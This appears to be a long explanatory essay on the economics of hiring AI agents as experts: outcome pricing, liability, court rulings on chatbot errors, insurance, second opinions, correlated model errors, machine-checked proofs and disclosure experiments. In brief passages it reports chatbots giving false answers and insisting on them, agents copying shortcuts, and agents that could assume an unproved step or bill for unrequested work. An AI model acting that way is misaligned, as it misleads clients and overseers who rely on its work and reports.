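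None of this shows that Intercom makes Fin guess. A seller whose agent misleads customers may lose the contract once the business finds out, and the business is more likely to find out if it checks some of the conversations itself. Answering also costs the seller money. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom initially expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, more than it charged.

Suppose a reviewer checks 68 of the 680 paid conversations at random and finds 6 wrong answers. If the contract applies that error rate to the whole bill, the seller refunds $59.40. The reviewer's time would probably cost more than that, and another random sample could easily have contained 3 errors or 9. The check is worth paying for mainly because a wrong answer can cost the business far more than $0.99, and because the seller now loses money on errors that customers never notice.

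### Clauses to ask for

Small clients usually have to accept the seller's standard terms, but large ones can negotiate. A client who pays an AI company by results should ask for the following:

- **A definition of success that doesn't rely on silence.** If the customer says nothing, the conversation should count as unknown, at a lower price or none until someone has checked a sample. The seller shouldn't be able to change the definition during the contract.
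- **A check by someone the seller doesn't pay.** The reviewer should choose jobs at random, and the error rate should reduce the whole bill. For a security review, the client can plant known holes and tie part of the fee to the share the agent finds, which turns a hidden failure into one that the client can prove.
- **A price for wrong answers that is higher than the fee.** The agent should be able to say "I don't know" or hand over to a person without penalty. The seller will want a limit on the total, which is reasonable.
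- **Enough time to discover the failure.** A day may be enough for a password reset. A tax opinion can fail years later, so a refund period that ends with the billing year covers almost none of the risk. Complaints should count however they arrive.
- **A remedy that costs the seller something.** A free rerun of the same agent is cheap for the seller and may repeat the mistake. If only the client can tell that a job failed, the seller could promise to have a human specialist redo it, as in Bester and Dahm's contract. If the failure can be proved, cash is better than credits, which are worth little to a client who wants to leave.
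- **Access to the work behind each charge.** This includes the conversation or code, the reason it counted as a success, and any estimate of its value. Where the seller counts hours, the client's own labor costs should set the rate.
- **A limit on work the client didn't request.** Refunds don't cover overtreatment, so the contract has to deal with it separately. The client can agree on the scope before the agent starts and refuse to count anything outside it towards the seller's results.

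## Deciding who bears the loss when an AI agent is wrong

A refund returns at most the fee, but a wrong tax opinion can cost the client many times that. Liability law can make the adviser pay for this larger loss. Under *strict liability*, the adviser pays whenever the opinion is wrong, however carefully they wrote it. Under *negligence*, the adviser pays only if they were careless.

Suppose that a wrong opinion costs the client 1,000 and that 10 in 100 opinions are wrong. An extra check by the adviser reduces the errors to 4 in 100. The check is worth making because it costs the adviser 30 per opinion and prevents an average loss of 60. Suppose also that clients can prove every error, and that a court treats an adviser as careless only if they skipped the check.

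| Average per opinion | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's cost without the check | 100 | 100 |
| Adviser's cost with the check | 70 | 30 |
| Client's uncompensated loss if the adviser checks | 0 | 40 |

Either rule gets the adviser to make the check, but under negligence the client bears the cost of the honest errors that remain.

Both rules give the adviser less reason to check when clients can't prove every error. Under strict liability, the adviser stops checking if clients prove fewer than half of the errors, because the check then saves less than 30 in damages. Under negligence, the adviser stops only if clients prove fewer than three in ten, because an adviser who checks owes no damages. But clients who claim negligence also have to prove carelessness. If they can do that only half the time, they have to prove six errors in ten before the adviser will check.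 Proving carelessness is especially hard with an AI agent, because outsiders rarely know how the developer tested it.

### How large the damages should be

In *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) ask what damages would make an expert both diagnose carefully and recommend the right work. In their model, nobody can observe the expert's effort, and the expert pays damages whenever a client proves that the work was wrong. Unlike in the standard model of liability, clients can also claim for overtreatment, although they may rarely be able to prove it.

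Their numerical example can describe a doctor who chooses between tablets, which cost 10 to provide, and an operation, which costs 30. Half of the patients need the operation. A patient who needs it but gets tablets loses 120 and can prove the mistake nine times in ten. A patient who has a needless operation loses 30 but can prove the mistake only one time in five.

A doctor who doesn't know what a patient needs does best by operating. Half of these operations are unnecessary, and each unnecessary one wastes 20 and causes 30 in harm. A diagnosis that prevents the unnecessary operations is therefore worth up to 25 per patient.

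Suppose the doctor earns the same profit from either treatment, and damages equal the patient's loss. Operating without a diagnosis costs the doctor an average of 3 in damages (½ × ⅕ × 30). The doctor will diagnose if it costs less than 3, and will otherwise operate to be safe. Higher damages for undertreatment wouldn't change this, because a doctor who operates on everyone never pays them. If the diagnosis can be wrong, higher damages can even lead the doctor to ignore a reassuring diagnosis, like the garage that fitted a cooler in every car once the compensation for failed gaskets was too high.

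Damages for needless operations have to rise to 250, more than eight times the harm, before the doctor will make every diagnosis that is worth its cost. The doctor also has to earn at least 25 per patient, or they would profit from turning away patients who are hard to diagnose.

Competition may not allow such a profit. When patients can push fees down, the efficient damages in the example are 500 for a needless operation and nothing for undertreatment, and the doctor makes a profit of 50 on an operation and none on tablets. A needless operation then earns the doctor 50 but costs 100 in damages on average, for a net loss of 50, which equals the waste and harm the operation causes.

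Even these damages work only if enough cases are unclear. The example assumes that the doctor recognizes the problem immediately in one patient out of five. If it were four out of five, patients would gain more from low fees than from careful diagnosis of the unclear cases. The best available damages would then be about 128, and the doctor would diagnose an unclear case only if the diagnosis cost less than 6.40. A client who bargains for a very low price may therefore get a hasty diagnosis even with a generous damages clause. Chen and colleagues show that a minimum price, or a duty to treat every patient the doctor has examined, would solve the problem.

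The efficient level of damages also depends on how often clients can prove their loss. If patients could prove half of the needless operations instead of a fifth, it would fall from 500 to 200. For a pure credence good, where clients can never prove their loss, no level of damages leads to efficient diagnosis.

### Who can prevent an agent's errors

An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so liability can improve its work only by changing what people do. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should put losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For an agent's errors, that could be the developer, the firm that deploys the agent or the professional who signs the work.

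The developer can train the model to flag uncertain answers, test it on professional tasks, and warn clients before changing it. One correction can prevent the same error for thousands of clients. But the developer rarely knows what a particular client will do with an answer.

The deploying firm chooses the agent's tasks, gives it the relevant documents and decides when it must hand over to a person. The firm can also check a sample of the results. It usually can't retrain the model, so it has to work around the model's weaknesses or buy a different model.

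A professional can look up the citations, redo the calculations or refuse to sign. Professional review costs more per job than the other precautions, but it is the only one that checks the particular work the client will rely on. Professionals also have reputations and licences to protect, so liability affects them more directly than it affects an agent.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the firm can't pay. A start-up with assets of $50,000 loses no more from a $5 million error than from a $50,000 one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger error.

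### What courts have decided

In an early case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger named Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he travelled. The airline refused his claim, then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today. The airline also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

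A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (summarized in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The ruling was based on negligence rather than strict liability, and a small-claims tribunal doesn't set binding precedent.

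A German court went further in May 2026, after a cosmetic clinic's chatbot gave the clinic's two directors specialist titles they didn't hold and a consumer organization sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible even if the chatbot had learned only from accurate data (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German cases as a sign that courts are in effect applying strict liability to what chatbots say on firms' own websites (*The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). However, the German court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and didn't award damages to anyone who had relied on them, and the clinic can still appeal.

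In June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google said it would appeal.

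A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university campus and received false information. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was right, offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court applied a negligence standard. The developer had warned users about errors and taken the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy, and Liang hadn't shown any loss. The court also held that the offer of compensation didn't bind the developer.

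National law and the facts of each case both explain some of the difference. Air Canada and the clinic could easily have checked what their chatbots said about their own fares and staff, whereas no developer can check every answer to every possible question. The publishers in Munich never chose to rely on Google's summary, so a warning to users did nothing to protect them.

Hong Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* argues that negligence should remain the general rule, and that calling an AI activity high-risk doesn't by itself justify strict liability. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues instead that the law should treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for contracts its employees sign in its name. A client would then have one obvious party to sue. California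 has taken a step in that direction. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 state law bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault.

### The Deloitte report

Deloitte's Australian firm signed a report that contained AI errors, and the client got some of its money back without going to court. Australia's employment department had hired the firm in December 2024, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

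Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor whose work he knew. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge, and alerted the media. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the client first asked Deloitte about the errors on August 22, after hearing from a journalist. The final report was seven weeks old by then.

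The letters also show that the employment department knew little about how Deloitte had produced the report. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told Australia's finance department that it had also used AI to summarize a court case and complete citations, which had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it about these other uses, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

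The department confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid the refund, which was about 22 percent of the original contract value. One senator said Deloitte should have repaid the full value. Deloitte corrected the citations and the account of the court case after a review directed by its own chief risk officer, and said its findings and recommendations still stood.

An expert in welfare law could spot the invented book immediately. Checking whether the recommendations were sound would take far more work, and the department had paid mainly for the recommendations.

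### Caps on what the seller owes

Contracts limit how much of a loss a client can pass back to an AI developer. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms limited most claims to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's US consumer terms set the limit at that amount or $100, whichever was higher. Under these limits, a client who paid $200 a month and lost $300,000 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $2,400, even if they proved their case.

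Developers set such caps because they charge a few cents for an answer without knowing whether the client will use it to plan a holiday or a merger. If liability were unlimited, clients planning holidays would have to pay for the risk of mergers. But both companies promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the models' output. They could estimate and partly control that risk, which suggests that large clients could negotiate more protection against errors in a narrow, well-tested task.

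Human professionals limit their liability too. Deloitte's letters to the department included a notice that a scheme under Australian law capped the firm's liability.

A firm that builds a service on another company's model can end up bearing most of the loss, because it is liable to its customers for a wrong answer but can recover little from the developer.

### What insurers will cover

A firm in that position may ask its insurer to cover the loss. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes insurers, courts and regulators as leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' invented answers. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damaged property. Professional liability policies matter more for bad advice, and the insurer W. R. Berkley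 has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for them.

Insurers worry about many claims arriving together. A faulty model update can mislead thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a mechanic's mistake damages one car.

Other insurers sell policies for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI tools that underperform. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose answers had been right 95 percent of the time and fell to 85 percent. Such a policy covers the decline, but it might pay nothing for the 5 percent of answers that the chatbot got wrong from the start. Businesses should check which standard the policy uses and who measures the performance.

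Chen and colleagues point out that liability insurance gives experts less reason to diagnose carefully, though it can also make them more willing to accept difficult clients. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by testing an AI agent before covering it and charging more for a worse one. But the insurer pays only for successful claims, so it has little reason to look for mistakes that clients would never notice.

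### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Contracts can't limit this liability, so a developer's usual cap wouldn't apply.

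The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. Someone whose agent destroys their family photographs could have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as €50,000 in tax penalties caused by an agent's bad advice.

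Even advice that injures someone may fall outside EU product liability law. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information likewise isn't a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as information or as a software malfunction.

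Clients with financial losses still have to rely on their contracts and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Discovering the error and proving it

Liability was by far the strongest safeguard in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, where sellers couldn't escape it. Outside the laboratory, the client first has to discover the error. Most errors in the cases above were false statements that somebody could recognize or look up. Rudge knew the academic literature, the publishers knew their own businesses, and Air Canada itself told Moffatt that the chatbot was wrong. A security hole an agent missed or a needlessly cautious tax opinion is much less likely to end up in court.

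The cap can greatly reduce the developer's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose that a wrong answer costs each affected client $300,000, that one client in five discovers the error, and that half of those can prove it. The developer would pay an average of $30,000 per error without a cap, but only $240 with the $2,400 cap. If a test that prevented one such error cost $1,000, the developer would have good reason to run it without the cap but not with it.

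Courts could in principle compensate for undiscovered errors by multiplying the damages in the cases that clients win. If clients prove one error in ten, damages would have to be ten times the loss. Awards are rarely close to that. Chen and colleagues cite a Missouri malpractice case in which the jury added $300,000 in punitive damages to about $570,000 in compensation, making the total about 1.5 times the compensation.

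Very high damages also give experts a reason to hide their mistakes. An adviser who finds an error in last year's opinion can often still correct it cheaply, but may stay silent if admitting it would mean paying ten times the client's loss. A contract can reduce this temptation by setting much lower damages for errors that the expert reports promptly.

Clients have a better chance of recovering a loss if they keep evidence, as Moffatt did by saving a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A client who uses an agent should keep the instructions, the documents the agent used, the model version and a log of the agent's actions, because the same request may produce a different answer a month later. Even with complete records, the client will usually need another expert's opinion to prove overtreatment.

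## Getting a second opinion and separating advice from sale

A client can bring in another expert before the work begins, rather than try to prove afterwards that the work was wrong. One way is *separation*, where one expert diagnoses the problem and a different one does the work. Another is a second opinion, where the client asks two experts who could each do the job and compares their recommendations.

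### Splitting the diagnosis from the repair

Darby and Karni discussed separating advice from sale as early as 1973. A mechanic who only inspects cars earns nothing from fitting coolers, so he has no reason to recommend an unnecessary one unless the garage that fits it pays him a commission.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the division between doctors and pharmacies as an example of separating advice from sale. This separation costs little because the pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient again. In surgery and car repair, the second expert would have to repeat much of the first one's work. For example, a mechanic who takes a gearbox apart to find the fault has already done much of the repair.

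In the example where a gasket costs 2, a cooler costs 6 and half of the cars need a cooler, a garage that always fits a cooler wastes an average of 2 per car. If a separate inspection means taking the engine apart twice, which costs an extra 3, separating advice from sale costs more than the waste it prevents. If the inspector only has to pass on a written diagnosis, which costs 0.20, separating them saves 1.80 per car.

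American doctors ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought their own scanners and could bill for them, according to a 2010 study of Medicare data that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe. Some of the extra scans may have been useful, since patients no longer had to go elsewhere for them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe a 2017 laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, in which one participant diagnosed and another treated. Separating the two roles reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent, and the overall gain of 5 percent wasn't statistically significant. Capitation, which pays doctors a fixed amount per patient, involves a similar trade-off.

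An adviser who is paid the same whatever happens also has little reason to diagnose carefully. Bester and Dahm's contract deals with this by paying the diagnosing expert less if the client reports a failure.

Clients can also separate advice from sale without the expert's consent, by taking the diagnosis elsewhere. If a garage recovers the cost of its diagnosis through the price of the repair, it loses money on owners who then go to a discounter for the repair. In a 2009 model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, experts respond by sometimes recommending the cheap service regardless of what the client needs, because a less informative recommendation is less useful to a client who wants to buy elsewhere.

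None of this corrects an honest mistake. If the inspector misjudges the damage, the garage will carry out the wrong repair unless it notices the error. A mechanic who made the diagnosis himself may be more likely than the garage to notice during the repair that something doesn't fit.

Separating advice from sale is often cheap with AI agents. A client can have one company's agent look for security holes and another company's agent fix them, so the first company can't earn money by fixing holes that don't matter. The second agent has to read the code again, but this usually costs far less than a second surgical examination.

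### Why shopping around doesn't end cheating

In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, Wolinsky (1993) showed that clients who seek several opinions can deter experts from cheating, and that experts may respond by specializing. A garage that does only small repairs gains nothing by telling a customer that the car needs a major repair, because the customer will take the car elsewhere. The customer can therefore believe that diagnosis even if the mechanic is selfish.

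Garages that do both repairs are harder to keep honest. Suppose they all charge 4.40 for a gasket and 6 for a cooler, and they have to fix the car but owners can't see which part they fitted. A garage earns 2.40 on a gasket that it bills correctly, nothing on a cooler, and 4 on a gasket that it bills as a cooler. An owner who is told the car needs a cooler can visit a second garage for about 0.27, and will accept whatever the second garage says.

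If every garage were honest, no owner would pay for a second visit, and garages could then cheat safely. Complete honesty therefore can't last. At these prices, there are three situations in which neither garages nor owners would gain by changing what they do:

| Minor faults that garages call major | Owners told "cooler" who try a second garage |
|---|---|
| One in three | 46% |
| One in two | 50% |
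| All | None |

In the middle row, when a garage tells an owner "cooler", there is a one-in-three chance that the car has only a minor fault, and the next garage will admit it half the time. A second visit therefore has a one-in-six chance of saving 1.60, so the expected saving is about equal to the cost of the visit. In the last row, a second visit is pointless because the next garage will lie too. Sülzle and Wambach found this pattern of three outcomes in 2005, in a model with fixed prices.

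Price competition may not stop experts from overstating problems, although a gasket specialist who can choose prices could break up the arrangement by undercutting the others. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026) models experts who compete on both prices and recommendations, and finds that they may still overstate problems even though some clients can get other opinions for free.

Better diagnosis may not help clients who can seek second opinions. *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) models experts who sometimes mistake a minor problem for a major one. If they become better at recognizing minor problems, they may cheat more, while clients search as much as before. A car owner deciding whether to try a second garage cares how often a major diagnosis is wrong, whether from error or dishonesty. If garages make fewer mistakes, they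 can lie more without making owners more suspicious.

### How shopping around affects the diagnosis

Clients who seek second opinions can make experts work harder on their diagnoses, but clients who search for a lower price can have the opposite effect. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models experts whose clients can't see how much effort they put into a diagnosis. The model has so many possible diagnoses that two experts who guess will never agree, so a client who waits for two matching recommendations rewards the experts who made the effort. Some experts will still guess, because if they were all careful, clients would accept the first recommendation and experts would have no reason to be careful.

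Price competition weakens an expert's reward for careful diagnosis. Suppose a careful diagnosis costs an expert 10 and leads to a sale half the time, since the other clients buy from someone else who reached the same conclusion. If the expert makes a profit of 40 on each sale, the diagnosis brings in an average of 20, more than it costs. If clients who compare prices push that profit down to 15, the diagnosis brings in only 7.50, and the expert does better to guess. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky conclude that limiting price competition could improve such a market.

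### What experts did when clients had another opinion

Some health systems encourage second opinions. Since 2016, German patients have had a right to a free second opinion before certain operations that doctors are thought to perform too often. Some Swiss insurers offer discounts of 10 to 15 percent to customers who promise to get one before certain surgeries.

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) tested whether second opinions reduce overtreatment, using a laboratory market where experts had to solve the problem but earned more from the expensive treatment. Overtreatment fell significantly when patients could pay for a second opinion. Lowering the price led patients to get more second opinions but didn't reduce overtreatment further. The market became more efficient overall only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of searching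 cancelled out the savings.

Experts have responded less in field studies. The Swiss dentists barely reacted when the patient mentioned an online opinion, recommending needless treatment on 27 percent of those visits, compared with 29 percent otherwise. In a study of Indian life insurance agents by Anagol and colleagues, mentioning another agent's recommendation made no difference overall. Advice improved when the earlier recommendation was bad, but the agents may have suggested something else only because the customer seemed to have rejected the first product.

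For *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers to 103 German repair shops. They had destroyed both memory modules, a fault that is harder to diagnose than the loose modules in the earlier German experiment. A fair price for the repair was about €194, and a replacement computer cost €750. The table leaves out two shops that handled only software.

| What the customer said about an earlier shop | Shops that fixed the computer | Average bill for a successful repair |
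|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 33 | €189 |
| It found a hardware problem (correct) | 23 of 34 | €212 |
| It said the computer was beyond repair (wrong) | 27 of 34 | €242 |

Mentioning another opinion made no significant difference to the success rate and didn't lower the bill. Customers who repeated the wrong diagnosis paid significantly more. Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops expected a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they said. In the garage example, this would raise a lie's average profit from 2.40 to 4. The shops may also have taken the wrong diagnosis to mean that the customer knew little about computers.

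The customer can still benefit from a second opinion by keeping it private. In a longer version of the study, *Reveal it or conceal it* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020), the researchers used their data to estimate the average cost of three strategies, including diagnosis fees and the price of a new computer if a shop recommended one:

- Visiting one shop and following its advice cost €277.
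- Telling a shop about an earlier opinion and then following its advice cost €347.
- Visiting two shops, telling neither about the other and choosing the cheaper repair cost €223.

The €70 penalty for mentioning the earlier opinion is uncertain, because about half of it comes from shops saying more often that the computer needed replacing, a difference that may be due to chance. The rest comes from higher bills.

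Getting two private opinions saved customers money mainly by catching mistakes. Of the shops that heard nothing about an earlier opinion, 12 percent wrongly recommended a new computer, but two randomly chosen shops would both do so only 1.5 percent of the time. Finding a lower price contributed little, because the cheaper of two quotes was only €27 below the average and the second diagnosis cost €38. Most of the mistakes were probably honest, since Bindra and colleagues attribute the failed repairs to a lack of skill.

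### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose a checker misses 20 out of 100 faults. If a second checker is equally good and their mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 20 percent of those 20, so 4 faults get past both. If the two tend to miss the same faults, and the second misses 60 percent of what the first missed, 12 get past both. The second opinion then catches 8 of the 20 missed faults rather than 16.

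Two checkers who have never met can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. If each checker misses 5 percent of easy faults and 35 percent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each still misses 20 percent overall. But the two together miss about 6 percent, rather than the 4 percent they would miss if their errors were independent. Shared training or a shared textbook can raise the figure further. The German shops all received computers with the same fault, so the estimate of 1.5 percent doesn't show how often two shops would both fail on a harder one.

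The client also needs a rule for when the checkers disagree. Suppose each checker also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound work, independently of any other checker.

| Rule | Faults missed if mistakes are unrelated | Faults missed if the second checker misses 60% of what the first missed | Sound work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one checker | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Act if either objects | 4% | 12% | 9.75% |
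| Act only if both object | 36% | 28% | 0.25% |

In a security review, it makes sense to act if either reviewer finds a problem, because a missed hole can do far more harm than a false alarm. When a patient may not need a dangerous operation, it is better to wait until both doctors find a problem. Waiting for agreement protects the patient much less if both doctors see a tumor that isn't there because they learned to read scans from the same mistaken guidelines.

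A less accurate checker can be the better choice for a second check if it catches more of what the first checker missed. Suppose the first checker misses 20 faults in 100. One candidate for the second check misses only 15 percent of all faults, but 60 percent of those the first checker missed, so 12 faults get past both. Another candidate misses 30 percent of all faults and 30 percent of those the first checker missed, so 6 get past both. To choose between them, a client can plant known faults, collect the ones the first checker missed, and see which candidate finds more of those.

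### Asking a second AI model

Different AI models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

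Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so a client should measure the overlap between current ones. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure what share of one model's mistakes another would miss.

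Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This can happen without any favoritism. Suppose a judge and two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the judge marks an answer right if it matches its own. The first model and the judge miss 12 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to about 7 of them. The second model's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, so the two miss only 4 of the same questions and agree on about one of those. The judge gives the first model about 79 points and the second about 65, although they are equally accurate.

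A client who wants a second opinion from an AI should use a different company's model and give it the original materials without the first model's answer. Agents that check each other's work also shouldn't see each other's shortcuts, because Vaid's experiments showed that agents tend to copy them.

Changing the method as well as the model may help more. For a security review, the client could run a conventional scanning program or have a person try to break in. Two models that learned a tax rule from the same outdated web pages may both apply it confidently, so one of them should look up the current text of the law and work from that.

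### Proofs that a computer can check

Some work needs no second expert, because a simple program can check it. The strongest check of this kind is a machine-checked proof, in which the author writes every step of an argument in a formal language and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The client doesn't have to trust the author, because the program will reject a faulty step whether the error was deliberate or accidental.

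Until recently, such proofs took so much skilled work that few clients could afford them. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first.

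OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model in the same month. About 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers of the other roughly 400 manuscripts had to follow the arguments themselves or find someone who could. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker would catch a sign error within an argument but might miss one in the statement being proved.

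The client still has to check that the proved statement is the one they needed. For example, a client wants a program that sorts invoices by date, and the agent proves that the program's output is always in date order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. The client also needs proof that the output contains exactly the invoices that went in.

Mistakes in a statement can be hard to spot because formal languages have their own conventions. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the numbers are whole numbers that can't be negative. A statement that looks right to an accountant could therefore treat a loss of 1 as zero. A statement can also include an assumption that is never true, in which case the proof is valid but doesn't apply to any real program.

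One of the results for the 123 libraries is useful even though it is narrow. It proves that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of security hole.

For example, a proof about memory errors wouldn't have revealed the flaw that let users overwrite other people's playlist descriptions. Finding that flaw would have required trying to prove that only a playlist's owner can change its descriptive data. An agent that wrongly assumed the existing check ensured this might not have thought to try.

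A proof also can't show that less work would have been enough. A program can meet every condition and still contain features nobody asked for, and an agent can charge for proving a property the client didn't need.

Separation is useful here because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The client can pay a specialist to write or review the statement and let an agent do the rest, since the computer will check the proof. The specialist can test the statement by writing several deliberately faulty programs, such as one that loses invoices and one that duplicates them, and checking that each violates the statement. The specialist should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, because an agent could have assumed the hardest step instead of proving it.

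A computer might check the calculations in a tax opinion, and even whether the conclusion follows from a formal version of the rules. The client would still need a tax adviser to say whether that version matches the law and whether the facts the opinion relies on fit the client's business.

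## Requiring experts to disclose conflicts and limits

A second opinion costs money, and a client who suspects nothing won't ask for one. Disclosure rules are cheaper and require the expert to tell the client why the advice might be bad. An expert can disclose a *conflict of interest* ("I gain if you follow this advice") or a limit ("I may be wrong about this"). A client who knows about a conflict can predict which way the advice is likely to lean. If a mechanic earns a commission on coolers, the owner should doubt a recommendation to replace the cooler more than one to replace the gasket. When an expert discloses a limit, any honest error could go either way, so the client mainly needs to know which advice to check.

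Conflicts of interest can do customers a lot of harm. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in a study of Indian life insurance agents by Anagol and colleagues, as few as 5 percent of recommendations suited the customer, and that agents commonly recommended products that raised their own commissions.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment on disclosure is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students either guessed the value of six jars of coins or advised a guesser. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

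The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while the others earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one version, the guesser saw a note in large type under the advice disclosing this conflict.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
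|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's average pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. The guessers trusted the advice less, and the gap between the average advice and the average guess grew by $2.67, but that wasn't enough to cancel the exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly, and their pay fell by about a fifth, though the drop in pay just missed statistical significance.

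The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. The students tended to undervalue the coins, so exaggerated advice often pushed them closer to the truth. Individual guesses were further off, presumably because some students discounted the advice too much and others too little.

Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of local houses with enough information to do it fairly well. Each adviser worked with the same partner for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000.

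### Why advisers exaggerate and clients go along

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. In *strategic exaggeration*, an adviser who expects the client to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, the adviser feels less guilty about giving biased advice because the client has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms in later experiments.

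Clients have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

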